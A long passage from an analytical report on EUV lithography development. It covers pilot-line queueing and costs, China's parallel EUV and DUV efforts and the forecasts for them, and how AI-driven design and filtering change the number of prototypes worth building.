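The evidence that researchers have to wait for these machines is mostly indirect. Bendik and colleagues wrote that progress on the finest resists was limited "in large part" by a lack of exposure systems. They were asking the US government for research money at the time, and one of them worked at Berkeley. When ASML and imec agreed in 2023 to extend their partnership, ASML said that keeping High-NA open to the whole industry after 2025 would need significant investment. In its 2025 overview, imec said it needed new equipment partly to add capacity and so speed up learning. All of these organisations benefit from more funding, and none of these statements includes a waiting time.

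TechRadar's *Intel says it has already passed a million High-NA EUV wafers* reports that ten High-NA scanners were running at four customers in September 2026, and three more were being shipped or installed. Together they had exposed about 1.35 million wafers, more than a million of them at Intel, including production wafers. Intel has at least three of these scanners, so it can test a new resist without asking anyone else for machine time. A small resist company has to use a shared laboratory or persuade a chipmaker to run the test.

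Exposure takes little time. ASML's newest High-NA model reached 135 wafers an hour in acceptance tests, according to Taiwanese outlet 聯合新聞網's *ASML High NA EUV 走向量產 已有4家客戶完成裝機*. At that speed, a standard batch of 25 wafers takes 11 minutes. Preparing the wafers, setting up the scanner, etching and inspection probably take up most of an experiment's time. A facility that adds only a scanner may therefore barely shorten its queue.

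Any shortage of pilot-line time probably matters most for variants of resists, masks and processes. These are cheap, so Nelson's reasoning favours trying them in parallel, and dozens can compete for the same few machines. There are far fewer rival scanners, and their makers do most of the early testing in-house.

### Why a nearly full facility is slow

Suppose a facility handles one experiment at a time and can finish 10 a month on average. Requests arrive at random, at an average of λ a month, and some experiments take much longer than others. In the standard queueing model, the average number of experiments waiting or running is λ/(10 − λ). Dividing by λ gives the average stay, from request to result:

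average stay in months = 1/(10 − λ)

| Requests a month | Experiments waiting or running | Average stay (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 9.5 | 19 | 2 |
| 9.9 | 99 | 10 |

The experiment takes about three days, and the rest of the stay is spent waiting. Requests sometimes bunch together, and a facility with little spare time takes months to clear the backlog.

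Shared pilot lines make parallel prototyping less useful than it looks to a single team. If the facility receives 8 requests a month and one sponsor adds enough branches to raise that to 9.5, every user's stay rises from half a month to two months. A project that needs six tests in series would then spend a year at the facility instead of three months. The sponsor's own later rounds would slow down too. Cheaper design work, for example through AI, could have the same effect if it led to more requests.

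A second, identical facility helps far more than its size suggests. The next table compares two ways of sharing the work.

| Arrangement | Stay at 9.5 requests a month | Stay at 19 requests a month |
|---|---|---|
| One facility | 2 months | Queue grows without limit |
| Two facilities, each with its own queue | 6 days | 2 months |
| Two facilities with one shared queue | 4 days | 1 month |

Doubling the capacity cuts the stay by more than 90 percent if the number of requests stays the same. If requests also double, the stay returns to its original length when each facility has its own queue. With a shared queue it is half as long, because neither site sits idle while the other has a backlog. A shared queue works only if an experiment can run equally well at either site. imec and Albany have chosen the same model of High-NA scanner, but their other machines and processes would also have to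 match.

Making experiments more predictable also shortens the average stay. If each one took exactly three days, the stay at 9.5 requests a month would be about one month instead of two. Reducing breakdowns helps too. ASML says its High-NA scanners are available 84 percent of the time and aims for 93 percent. If the scanner set the pace, a facility that could run 10 experiments a month without downtime would manage 8.4 now and 9.3 at the target. At 8 requests a month, reaching the target would cut the average stay from 2.5 months to about three weeks without a new building.

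These figures only illustrate the pattern, because real facilities also schedule their work, run several experiments at once and move urgent ones forward. The steep rise near full capacity also appears in more complicated models.

### What another line costs

Two new High-NA facilities show how much money and time are involved. The European one is NanoIC, a pilot line at imec for chips beyond the 2-nanometre generation.

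| | NanoIC, Leuven | High-NA centre, Albany |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | May 2024 | December 2023 |
| First scanner parts on site | March 2026 | July 2026 |
| Scanner ready for use | Expected by the end of 2026 | Expected in December 2026 |
| Budget | €2.5 billion | $10 billion |
| Public share | €1.4 billion | $1 billion |

The budgets are hard to compare. The European Commission's *EU invests €700 million in newly opened NanoIC* (2026) lists €700 million from the EU, the same amount from national and regional governments, and the rest from industry. Techzine's *Imec opens NanoIC line for ultra-advanced chips* names ASML as the largest private contributor. Albany's total includes $9 billion of private investment, which is probably much more than the centre itself costs. Boursorama's *Albany NanoTech accueille la première machine High NA d'ASML installée aux Etats-Unis* estimates that the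 scanner accounts for about $400 million of it.

Both projects took two and a half to three years at sites that already had cleanrooms, staff and other EUV machines, and a line on an empty site would take longer. Installation took up part of that time. In *Intel Starts Shipping High-NA EUV Silicon*, Cutress (2026) recalls visiting Intel's first High-NA scanner in April 2024, just after its assembly, when test wafers were still a few months away. Silicon Saxony (2026) reports that imec received its scanner in March 2026 and expected to finish qualifying it in the fourth quarter, while the Veldhoven laboratory stayed open.

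Even at these prices, keeping a line nearly full may cost more in delays than it saves. Suppose a €2.5 billion line lasts five years and can run at most 10 experiments a month (an invented figure). It costs about €42 million a month, or €5.2 million per experiment at 8 a month and €4.4 million at 9.5. Running 9.5 instead of 8 saves €0.8 million per experiment but makes the average experiment take a month and a half longer. The saving is worthwhile only if delaying an average experiment by a month costs less than about €0.55 million. At Mansfield's median elasticity, the hypothetical $1 billion tool project would pay about $17 million to save a month. If even one experiment in 20 is holding up a project like that, the line should keep its spare capacity.

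Access to scanners limits pilot lines as well as money, because factories need the same machines. For High-NA scanners, the conflict is still mild. TrendForce (2026) cites a Reuters report that fewer than a dozen existed in March 2026, but Samsung plans to use them in volume production only by 2028 and TSMC from 2030, so shared laboratories can get them now without taking much output from factories. The conflict is sharper for older EUV machines, because AI chips already depend on them. On Patel's figures, each one that goes to a laboratory instead of a factory reduces new data-centre capacity by nearly 0.3 gigawatts a year.

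New lines also need experienced people. imec launched a recruitment programme for NanoIC, and NY Creates promises hundreds of permanent jobs at Albany in *Governor Hochul Celebrates Official Opening of Major New R&D Center*. Engineers who have run an EUV machine mostly work for ASML, its customers or an existing laboratory. If a new line hires them from another shared line, total capacity grows by less than one would expect from the budget.

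### Who is still building

Europe is adding the most shared capacity. According to eeNews Europe, NanoIC is one of five pilot lines that share €3.7 billion of EU and national money, though the other four work on different technologies. NanoIC is open to start-ups, universities and large companies, which will bring in people who could not test at all before, but their requests will use up some of the new capacity. Wiley Industry News' *Imec opens NanoIC pilot line to promote sub-2 nm chip technology* (2026) reports that imec plans another 4,000 square metres of cleanroom, twice the size of the extension it opened in February 2026.

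The United States planned three federal research facilities and then cancelled them. Natcast, the non-profit the government had chosen to run them, opened an EUV centre at Albany in July 2025 (Natcast, 2025). The plan was to spend up to $825 million on it and offer High-NA by 2026, according to AIP. Weeks later the Commerce Department said the previous administration had created Natcast illegally, refused to honour an agreement worth up to $7.4 billion, and moved the programme to NIST, the federal standards agency. The decision also affected a piloting facility planned for Arizona, according to Manufacturing Dive. That facility had been due to open in 2028, but this was increasingly unlikely without the money, according to Tom's Hardware.

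The US government continued some of its chip funding. By April 2026 it had paid companies $13.1 billion of the $31.5 billion it had awarded them for factories and equipment, according to GAO, the congressional auditor. Albany's High-NA centre went ahead with state and company money. It is unclear how much machine time the lost federal funding would have bought for small companies and universities.

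A newer federal pilot, which began in September 2026, tries to get more out of existing facilities. The Department of Energy is giving chip companies easier access to Berkeley and to Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, and NY Creates is helping to choose and run the experiments, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOE Backs Pilot on Chip Lithography & Metrology Research*. The pilot also aims to shorten the time it takes to analyse results, which would let the same machines run more experiments if analysis is the limiting step.

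## What does China's programme show about funding several routes at once?

The shared lines in Europe and the United States all depend on scanners from ASML. Chinese chipmakers can't buy an EUV scanner, because the Netherlands blocked the first sale in 2019 under American pressure and export controls have stopped any others since. China is trying to build its own. It is paying for a complete prototype, several light sources and new deep ultraviolet (DUV) scanners at the same time. Its engineers already know that EUV lithography works, so they pursue several routes at once for different reasons than Intel or ASML did in the 1990s.

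### What is known about the Shenzhen prototype

Most public knowledge of the main project comes from anonymous sources. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) relied mainly on two people familiar with the project, who said a team in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen finished an EUV prototype in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made any working chips. After failing to match the size of ASML's machine, the team made its own many times larger to get more power, and it filled nearly a whole factory floor. The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic.

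Chinese authorities and Huawei, the electronics company that reportedly coordinates the work, did not respond to questions. Later statements are consistent with the report but do not confirm its details. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *华为余承东：中国正研发极紫外光刻设备*, Richard Yu, a senior Huawei executive, told foreign journalists on 29 September 2026 that China was developing EUV equipment, for which he gave no timetable, but still relied on DUV for its advanced chips.

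The account of Huawei's role also comes from unnamed sources, who told Reuters that the government runs the project while Huawei coordinates companies and state institutes that employ thousands of engineers. According to the article, teams inside Huawei don't know what the other teams are working on.

The recruitment drive is better documented. Government policy papers show that from 2019 China offered chip experts working abroad signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan (roughly $420,000 to $700,000), plus help with buying a home. The Changchun Institute of Optics, Fine Mechanics and Physics (CIOMP) advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers on its website. Lin Nan, who once headed light source technology at ASML, now leads a team at a state optics institute in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV sources in 18 months, according to patent records. The unnamed sources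 say that former ASML engineers worked in Shenzhen under false names, and that the Shenzhen team could hardly have copied the machine without them.

Nobody has published a budget for the prototype. *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) reports that China's national chip fund, the Big Fund, plans to invest $48 billion in its third phase, with lithography as a target. That sum has to cover the whole chip industry, so it can't be compared directly with the €6 billion ASML spent on EUV.

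### The parallel routes

The table lists the main routes and the latest stage that their developers or the press have reported.

| Route | Developer | Known funding | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete EUV prototype | State project in Shenzhen, with Huawei | Unknown | Produces light, no working chips |
| Laser-triggered discharge source (LDP) | Harbin Institute of Technology and, by some accounts, Huawei | Unknown | Experiments |
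| Laser-produced plasma (LPP) source | Langdao Silex, Shanghai | Several private rounds, amounts unknown | Prototype shown switched off, October 2026 |
| LPP source with solid-state lasers | EUVIC Optics, Shenzhen | 50 million yuan | Tabletop prototype |
| Accelerator light source | Tsinghua University | Reported money for a test site | Early research |
| Immersion DUV scanner | Aishengna, Shanghai | 7 billion yuan in registered capital | About five machines planned for 2026 |

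Researchers at Harbin are experimenting with LDP. IO+'s *China's all-or-nothing race for chip independence* (2025) describes it as cheaper and more compact in theory but historically less stable at high power. Ushio's version still had this problem when it lost out in Europe. Reuters did not report which kind of source the Shenzhen prototype uses, so it is unclear whether the Harbin work contributes to it.

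Langdao Silex grew out of a plasma laboratory at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Its backers include SMIC Capital, an investment firm linked to China's leading chipmaker, according to *Китай впервые показал прототип собственного источника EUV-излучения для передовой литографии* (2026). The company claims more than 15 watts of EUV light and over 100 hours of continuous running. Tom's Hardware suspects that it measured the power at the plasma, not after the collector mirror. The other specifications fit that suspicion, because a 1,000-watt laser with a conversion efficiency of 2 percent makes about 20 watts at the plasma. Cymer's 2013 source delivered about a sixth of the EUV light it made. With the same losses, 15 watts at the plasma would put 2.5 watts into a scanner, or 1 percent of the 250 watts that factories needed.

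EUVIC Optics has changed the standard LPP design by using solid-state lasers instead of carbon-dioxide ones, a collector made of many small mirrors instead of one large one, and wider droplet nozzles that should clog less. *На пути к передовому китайскому литографу* (2026) reports that the company also protects the mirrors with flowing hydrogen and a film of carbon nanotubes. Solid-state lasers turn more of their electricity into light, but their shorter wavelength heats a denser plasma, which tends to reabsorb more of the EUV light. According to TecnoAndroid's *EuvLight raccoglie 50 milioni di yuan per la luce EUV cinese*, the company told investors that its prototype could already be used to inspect chips and develop resists. Both uses need much less light than a scanner does.

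Tsinghua's accelerator project uses steady-state microbunching. Electrons circulate in a ring, where a laser gathers them into bunches so short that the electrons in each bunch radiate in step, which makes the light much stronger. The project has reportedly received money for a test site in Xiongan, a new city near Beijing. Low and colleagues call the approach early-stage and advise heavy scepticism.

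Aishengna is furthest along, though its scanners use an older type of light, deep ultraviolet (DUV). The Standard's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the little-known state-owned company plans to produce about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. Company records confirm its capital and its two state-owned shareholders, but the production plans come from unnamed sources. One of them said Aishengna had taken in teams from two rivals, the older state-backed toolmaker SMEE and Yuliangsheng, a newer firm tied to Huawei.

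Aishengna's registered capital, which isn't the same as money spent, is 140 times what EUVIC raised. On paper, this fits Nelson's advice to run several branches only while they are cheap. Merging the DUV teams avoids paying for two sets of full-size scanners, but it also means that a bad design choice would affect both teams. However, SMEE was still exhibiting its own scanner design in November 2026, so the new company has not fully absorbed it.

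### Past claims and what happened

In March 2025 several news sites reported that Huawei had built an EUV machine with an LDP source. Techzine's *ASML expands in China, but Huawei emerges as EUV challenger* reported that Huawei was preparing the machine for mass production in 2026, and other accounts promised trial production in 2025. TechPowerUp wrote that SMIC was already helping to integrate the machines, but that questions remained about their resolution and throughput. Both forecasts appear to have been wrong. The Shenzhen prototype had made no chips by December 2025, and in August 2026 *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) still described a prototype that had made none. Yu's remarks in September 2026 make it unlikely that any EUV machine was in mass production by then.

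SMEE's record explains some of the scepticism about Chinese announcements. It built a prototype scanner for 90-nanometre chips in 2011 but has sold almost no scanners of that kind. In December 2023 a shareholder posted that SMEE had developed a 28-nanometre machine, then quickly deleted the post. Two years later the science ministry announced a contract with SMEE for a scanner numbered SSC800/10, and people took the "800" to mean that it was the 28-nanometre machine. The scanner was apparently a less advanced tool using 248-nanometre light, as Low and colleagues recount.

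SMEE now claims, more modestly, that several of its older-type scanners, which use 248- or 365-nanometre light, have helped leading Chinese chipmakers produce more than 10 million wafers, with over 92 percent running time. Global Times' *China’s SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE* reported this in November 2026. If the wafer count includes every pass through a machine, a dozen scanners working at 100 wafers an hour could reach it in about a year. That would still be a big change from June, when Low and colleagues found that the only tools SMEE had sold for any length of time were 365-nanometre ones, mostly for packaging finished chips.

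In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner and that mass production might start as early as 2027. Production had reportedly begun by July 2026, earlier than forecast, although five machines a year is far fewer than ASML's 130.

Companies and institutes have reasons to announce prototypes early. In *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Kim Hyung-joon, a materials scientist at Seoul National University, says state-backed projects are under pressure to show results, which also help them attract money. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, thinks China may also want to persuade the United States that export controls are pointless. He compares the Langdao source to one from the South Korean company Esol, which could truthfully claim to have made EUV light and printed a pattern, though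 this had little significance for commercial chipmaking.

### How a follower differs from a pioneer

Chinese planners know that tin plasma and multilayer mirrors can replace ordinary optics, whereas in the 1990s nobody knew which technology would. China can skip the work on liquid xenon that preceded tin droplets, for example, and read decades of published EUV research. Jeff Koch, a former ASML engineer at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Reuters that there is "no doubt this is technically feasible" and that only the timeline is in question.

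The planner doesn't know which parts China will be able to make or buy. ASML's suppliers had decades of experience before EUV, and ASML's contracts stop the main ones from selling EUV components to anyone else. The German company Trumpf supplies the powerful carbon-dioxide laser, so a source that uses solid-state lasers or an electrical discharge would give China an alternative if it can't copy that laser. An accelerator would need neither that laser nor tin. EUVIC's collector of small mirrors is easier to make than a single large one.

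All of these light sources need the same kind of extremely precise projection mirrors between the mask and the wafer. Zeiss makes those mirrors in a subsidiary that works only with ASML, which owns 24.9 percent of it. The people who spoke to Reuters said the prototype lags behind ASML's machines mainly because it lacks such optics.

The team has reportedly tried three ways around this. CIOMP is developing mirrors and got the prototype running by bringing the EUV light into its optical system, though the optics still need a lot of refinement. The team also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon and salvages parts from older ASML machines. Most of those must be DUV machines, since ASML says it has never sold an EUV system to a customer in China. Their stages and sensors might be useful, but their glass lenses would absorb EUV light.

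The benefit of funding several projects depends on how they are divided between components, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose China can fund five projects in total, each light-source project has a 50 percent chance of success, each optics project has a 30 percent chance, and the outcomes are independent. A working machine needs at least one success of each kind.

| Light-source projects | Optics projects | Chance of a working pair |
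|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 28% |
| 3 | 2 | 45% |
| 2 | 3 | 49% |
| 1 | 4 | 38% |

With four sources and one optics project, adding a fifth source that was certain to work would raise the chance of success only to 30 percent, while adding a second optics project would raise it to 48 percent. The gain would be smaller in practice because real optics projects cost more and probably share the same few experts, but a planner would still want to shift parallel projects towards the part most likely to fail.

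By contrast, at least five publicly known groups work on light sources, while CIOMP is the only Chinese optics developer that Reuters named. The real imbalance may be smaller, because the state keeps much of the work secret and start-ups have more reason to advertise. Light sources also suit private investors better. A start-up can sell a weak source for inspecting masks or testing resists years before China has a scanner, but there is hardly any market for a set of EUV projection mirrors without the rest of the machine.

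Huawei is also preparing for the possibility of having no EUV machine. Its newest phone processor uses a design it calls LogicFolding, which stacks layers of logic circuits to shorten the connections between them. Huawei expects such chips to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031 without making features that small. If that works, it could weaken the case for an emergency EUV effort, as immersion lithography did for Western chipmakers. Stacking doesn't ease the shortage of chipmaking capacity, because each layer needs its own transistors, and Yu said China's advanced capacity still falls short of demand.

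### The case that money is compressing the schedule

A follower can learn from a pioneer's tests by hiring people who have seen the results. When the Shenzhen project recruits a retired ASML engineer, it gets some of what ASML learned from years of serial iteration without repeating all the tests. At $700,000, such a recruit costs less than 1 percent as much as ASML's 2010 pre-production machine.

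The Chinese state can also keep paying through years without sales, which Nikon could not do and ASML managed only with its customers' money. ASML's suppliers needed a business case before they invested in EUV parts, while Chinese suppliers know the government wants the machine. Low and colleagues also estimate that Chinese chipmakers might want more than 100 EUV machines a year, compared with the tens a year that ASML sold early on.

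The state may accept a worse machine, which would also bring the finish date forward. According to IO+, a scanner yielding only 20 percent usable chips would be ruinous for a commercial factory but might be acceptable for military purposes. At that yield, a working chip costs 4.5 times as much to make as it does at 90 percent. A government that can pay that much can get chips before the last years of reliability work are finished.

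TrendForce argued in July 2026 that mass-producing lithography machines is ultimately a matter of time and capital for China. The DUV scanners are the best evidence so far that money can replace time, since sources reported production less than a year after they had reported testing. But Yuliangsheng was founded in 2022 and SMEE has worked on DUV since 2002, so whether this was fast depends on the starting point.

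China's EUV prototype is weaker evidence. It came about six years after the country began its current drive for chip independence. EUV LLC completed its prototype four years after its 1997 agreement, although its laboratories had already worked on EUV for years. The Shenzhen team had a finished machine to imitate and still seems to have taken a comparable time, though outsiders don't know when it started.

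### The case that the hardest serial steps remain

Former ASML engineers can pass on what they know about ASML's machine, but Zeiss polishes the mirrors, and ASML shares its EUV knowledge only with selected employees. Recruits therefore bring only part of the solution, and some of what they know will not apply to a machine that is many times larger than ASML's and uses different parts.

Substitute parts can create faults that ASML never had. In the earlier example, five faults that hid one another took 60 months to work through. Suppose a follower knows about all five in advance and designs them out, but its own lasers, mirrors and stages introduce three new ones. At 12 months each, it still needs 36 months after the machine first runs. Knowing about the old faults saves 24 months, but buying more prototypes would save little of the remaining 36.

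Secrecy makes those faults harder to find. Scherer thought parallel teams might help each other by trading ideas, but Huawei's teams can't do that if they don't know what the others are doing. Engineers who each know only one part would find it very hard to diagnose a fault like the particles on ASML's masks, which involved the light, the gas and the mirrors together. The coordinators could share results between teams, but they would have to recognise which results matter.

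TrendForce (2025) estimates that the EUV light source, the optics, the mask and the exposure environment each took around ten years of research and gradual improvement to approach factory readiness. ASML and its partners worked on these in parallel, so the whole effort took far less than 40 years. China can also work on them in parallel, but spending more on one doesn't speed up the others, and the tool can't be ready until the slowest of them is.

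Chipmakers would then have to adopt the machine and help improve it, as TSMC, Intel and Samsung did for ASML. SMIC and its Chinese competitors are less experienced, and export controls limit the etching and measuring tools they can use to check a scanner's output. Chinese companies also supply less than 1 percent of the resists for the two more advanced kinds of DUV machine, and have barely started on EUV resists.

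Huawei's influence may also complicate cooperation. American Affairs reports that other Chinese chip firms are wary of its growing dominance. Huawei has pressed SMIC to make its most advanced designs on older ASML machines, often with low and inconsistent yields. A chipmaker might hesitate to share detailed process data with a toolmaker tied to such a powerful customer.

### Reading the forecasts

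Forecasts for Chinese EUV range from 2028 to about 2040, largely because forecasters are predicting different events. The Swiss bank UBS expects no viable Chinese EUV machine within a decade but high-volume use of immersion DUV in two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026).

| Forecast from | Event | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
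| Chinese government, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2028 |
| People close to the project, via Reuters | Working chips from the prototype | 2030 |
| Patel, March 2026 | Pre-commercial EUV machines | By 2030 |
| Langdao Silex, 2026 | Commercial light source | 2029 to 2031 |
| Low and colleagues, June 2026 | Large-scale commercial use of EUV | 2037 to 2039 |
| UBS, September 2026 | Viable EUV machine | After 2036 |

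The early and late dates could both be right. ASML's alpha tools made their first test chips two years after they shipped, and consumer products followed 11 years after that. The Shenzhen project could meet its 2028 target and still be a decade away from a machine that a factory would choose to buy.

Low and colleagues got their range by adding 12 to 14 years, based on ASML's experience, to the date of the Shenzhen prototype. The result depends on which ASML machine the prototype resembles. If it is closer to ASML's first prototype, from 2001, the 18 years ASML then took to reach commercial chips would put China's date at 2043. UBS places China's programme at about where ASML was in 2004, which would put the date at 2041, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML’s top tool this decade*.

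All these dates assume that China goes no faster than ASML did. If it could halve the 12 to 14 years, it would have commercial EUV in 2031 or 2032. Low and colleagues describe their range as a baseline to adjust, and they list as an open question whether China can do the work in parallel or will have to wait for a few components and for integration. China's advantages as a follower seem strong enough to justify a date somewhat before 2037, but halving the time would also require the optics to be ready quickly, and there is little public evidence that they will be.

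Low and colleagues also warn that although funding several competing projects avoids a single point of failure, it can leave each one with too little money and too few factory partners. They advise watching whether SMIC runs real wafers through many domestic scanners, which they consider much better evidence than an announced breakthrough. SMIC, Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT were due to receive the first of the new DUV machines in 2026.

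## Would cheap AI-generated designs make more prototypes worth building?

Funding several projects at once can leave each one short of money, as Low and colleagues warned about China's EUV programme. That would matter less if each project cost less, and software can now design some kinds of hardware in minutes or weeks. Cheaper designs make it worthwhile to build more prototypes, but software that can identify the good designs before anyone builds them often reduces the number worth building, because the sponsor needs fewer attempts.

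### What free design leaves to pay for

The sponsor of a branch pays engineers to design the prototype, a workshop to build it and a test site to run it. If design is 60 percent of the cost of a $10 million branch, making design free cuts the total to $4 million, but if design is 10 percent, the branch still costs $9 million.

Design is probably a small share of the cost of one more prototype of a complete lithography machine. A second copy of ASML's 2010 pre-production machine needed almost no new design work, yet each machine cost about $120 million. Some of that price was profit and repayment of earlier research, but even a new variant designed for free would need a similar set of mirrors, stages and lasers. A tin-droplet nozzle, by contrast, is small, so the engineers' time may well be most of its cost, although testing it properly takes a vacuum chamber and a working laser.

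Rocket engines are a useful comparison because, like EUV light sources, they run extremely hot and engineers have to run them to find out whether they work. The Aerospace Corporation's *Evaluation and Test Requirements for Liquid Rocket Engines* (2025) describes engine testing and test hardware as a major portion of development cost. Free design would have removed little of the work in a recent test campaign by The Exploration Company, a European firm. European Spaceflight's *The Exploration Company Fires Up Rocket Engine for Moon Lander* reports that engineers compared two versions of the engine in 26 firings over seven weeks, with a total running time of 375 seconds. According to The Exploration Company (2026), more than fifty people outside the control room helped to get the engine ready, including staff who machined parts and arranged late-night shipments.

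### Nelson's fighter with cheaper prototypes

In Nelson's fighter example, an air force chooses how many prototypes to build at $10 million each, and a month of delay costs $1 million. To see what cheaper branches change, write c for the cost of a prototype in millions of dollars and q for the chance that a design is poor. With N prototypes, the expected total of money and delay is

total = 90 + cN + 80 × q^N

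and the Nth prototype is worth building if

80 × (1 − q) × q^(N − 1) > c

With Nelson's q of 0.6, the fifth prototype saves $4.1 million and the sixth saves $2.5 million. If free design cuts the cost of each prototype to $4 million, the air force should build five instead of three.

| Cost of a prototype ($ million) | Best number | Expected time (months) | Total with delay ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
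| 10 | 3 | 46.5 | 137.3 |
| 4 | 5 | 42.3 | 116.2 |
| 1 | 7 | 40.8 | 99.2 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 40.1 | 91.4 |

If prototypes cost 99 percent less, the best number to build would only quadruple, because each extra prototype saves 40 percent less than the one before it, so its cost has to fall by about another 40 percent to justify it. The project would be only 14 percent shorter, because the fighter can't be ready in under 40 months.

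The air force gains $21 million when the cost per prototype falls from $10 million to $4 million, but $18 million of that comes from paying less for the three prototypes it would have built anyway. The two additional prototypes contribute about $3 million.

The effect is even weaker when time is very valuable, as it may be for lithography while demand for chips grows quickly. If a month is worth $10 million, the air force should build six prototypes at the original cost and seven at $4 million. The increase is small because nearly every prototype that could help was already worth paying for.

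AI could save more time by making design faster than by making it cheaper. If it shortened the prototype and finishing stages by five months each, the expected time with three prototypes would fall by 10 months, from 46.5 to 36.5. That is more than twice the saving from building five prototypes instead of three. The five months is an invented figure, and AI could save that much only if engineers spend at least that long on design in each stage.

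### When software picks the designs

AI can also filter designs by predicting which will succeed. If this raises the chance that a prototype is good from 0.4 to 0.7, and a prototype still costs $10 million, the air force should build two. The expected time is then 42.7 months and the total is $117.2 million. This gives almost the same benefit as free design, with two prototypes instead of five.

With both improvements at once, the best number of prototypes is three, the same number Nelson started with, so counting prototypes would not reveal the effect of AI. The expected time would be 40.8 months and the total cost $104.2 million.

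Filtering designs doesn't always reduce the number of prototypes worth building. *Superhuman Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2022) models innovation as a search through many possible combinations and finds that AI prediction can raise or lower the demand for testing, depending on the type of innovation. Nelson's example shows one way this can happen. In the next table, every prototype costs $10 million.

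| Chance that a design is good | Best number | Expected time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 68.5 |
| 0.2 | 3 | 55.4 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 46.5 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 42.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 43.0 |

When nearly every design fails, building a second prototype is a waste of money, but a better filter for choosing which designs to build can make it worthwhile. If most designs already work, a second prototype is rarely needed as a backup, and a better filter makes it even less likely to be needed. Better filtering should therefore lead to more prototypes of long shots, such as an unproven kind of light source, and fewer prototypes of small variations on a working nozzle.

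Better prediction also adds the most profit when each trial is unlikely to succeed. Scherer calculated the profit from a drug search in which each trial costs $1,000 and a success brings in $25,000 a year. With a 1 percent chance of success per trial, the best single round of trials earned 32 percent of the maximum possible profit. With a 20 percent chance, it earned 93 percent. Most of that improvement came as the chance rose from 1 to 5 percent.

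In his dartboard experiment, perfect aim represents a perfect filter. At $4,000 a dart, a player who throws at random should throw at least 100 darts, while a player with perfect aim should throw 29. If the price falls from $12,000 to $2,000, the player with perfect aim should throw 39 darts instead of 15. Both players should throw more darts when darts are cheaper, but the better player always needs fewer.

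### Many designs from one model

A program that generates a hundred designs may be generating a hundred versions of the same idea. In the bell-curve example, where a team builds several designs and keeps the best, this similarity reduces the gain by a simple factor. Let r be the correlation between designs, and split the quality of each one into a part that all of them share and a part of its own:

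quality = √r × shared part + √(1 − r) × own part

The shared part is the same in every design, so picking the best one lets the team choose only among the parts that differ. The expected gain over a single design is therefore √(1 − r) times what it would be if the designs were independent. The table gives that gain in standard deviations.

| Correlation between designs | Best of 3 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
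|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 1.54 | 2.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 1.09 | 1.77 |
| 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.69 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.79 |

At a correlation of 0.9, a hundred designs are worth less than three independent ones. Random throws at Scherer's dartboard also waste money, even without correlation. Out of 100 throws, about 36 hit a cell that an earlier dart had already hit, so they earn nothing.

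Designs from one program can also fail together. A program that shared engineers' mistaken idea of what caused the blur in calcium fluoride would have put the same flaw into every 157-nanometre lens it designed. Suppose a program has a 20 percent chance of having an error that ruins all its designs for the fighter, and otherwise each design has a 50 percent chance of being good. A single design still has a 40 percent chance overall, as in Nelson's example, but the chance that five designs are all poor rises from 8 percent to 22.5 percent. The expected time with five is 46.8 months, slightly longer than with three independent designs at the full price. Unlimited prototypes would reduce it only to 46 months.

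The air force could recover most of the loss by taking three designs from one program and two from another built on different data and assumptions. If the two programs' errors are unrelated, the expected time falls to 43.6 months. Splitting the designs between two programs trained on the same simulations would help much less.

### Radio chips

Software has designed working parts for radio chips, which send and receive wireless signals. These chips contain metal structures, such as filters and antennas, whose shapes determine how they handle a signal. Engineers normally start from a few standard shapes and adjust them. Karahan, Liu and colleagues write in *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* that this work can require years of expertise.

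Their group at Princeton trained a neural network to predict how any shape would behave, which takes far less time than simulating it. A program then used the network to assess 4,000 candidate shapes, altered the best at random to make 4,000 new ones, and repeated the process. *Researchers used deep learning and an evolutionary algorithm to design chips* puts the design time for a chip 300 micrometres square at about six minutes, compared with 21 days by earlier methods. A foundry made some of the designs in a standard 90-nanometre process, according to MathWorks, and they performed much as the network had predicted.

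A University of Southern California group uses a similar method. USC Viterbi's *This Algorithmic Framework Is Discovering Novel Chip Designs Never Invented Before* (2026) reports that the group's algorithm tries thousands of layouts, considering only those that existing factories can make. Tower Semiconductor, a contract chipmaker, has produced the resulting chips on its ordinary production line in Newport Beach, California.

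In both projects, a computer screened thousands of designs so that people could build a few. This helps if the predictions are accurate enough. Suppose performance follows a bell curve and a program picks the design it predicts will be best from 4,000 candidates. If the correlation between predicted and real performance is 0.5, the chosen design should be about 1.8 standard deviations better than average, which is better than the expected best of ten designs built without screening. If the correlation is only 0.2, the chosen design should be about 0.7 standard deviations better than average, and building three unscreened designs and keeping the best would be the better choice.

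The prediction was good for radio chips because engineers know the equations for electric and magnetic fields and can simulate as many training examples as they want. They have no equally reliable way to simulate how tin builds up on a mirror over months. A program that picks the best of thousands of predictions also tends to pick designs whose quality it has overestimated, especially when the designs differ a lot from the training data.

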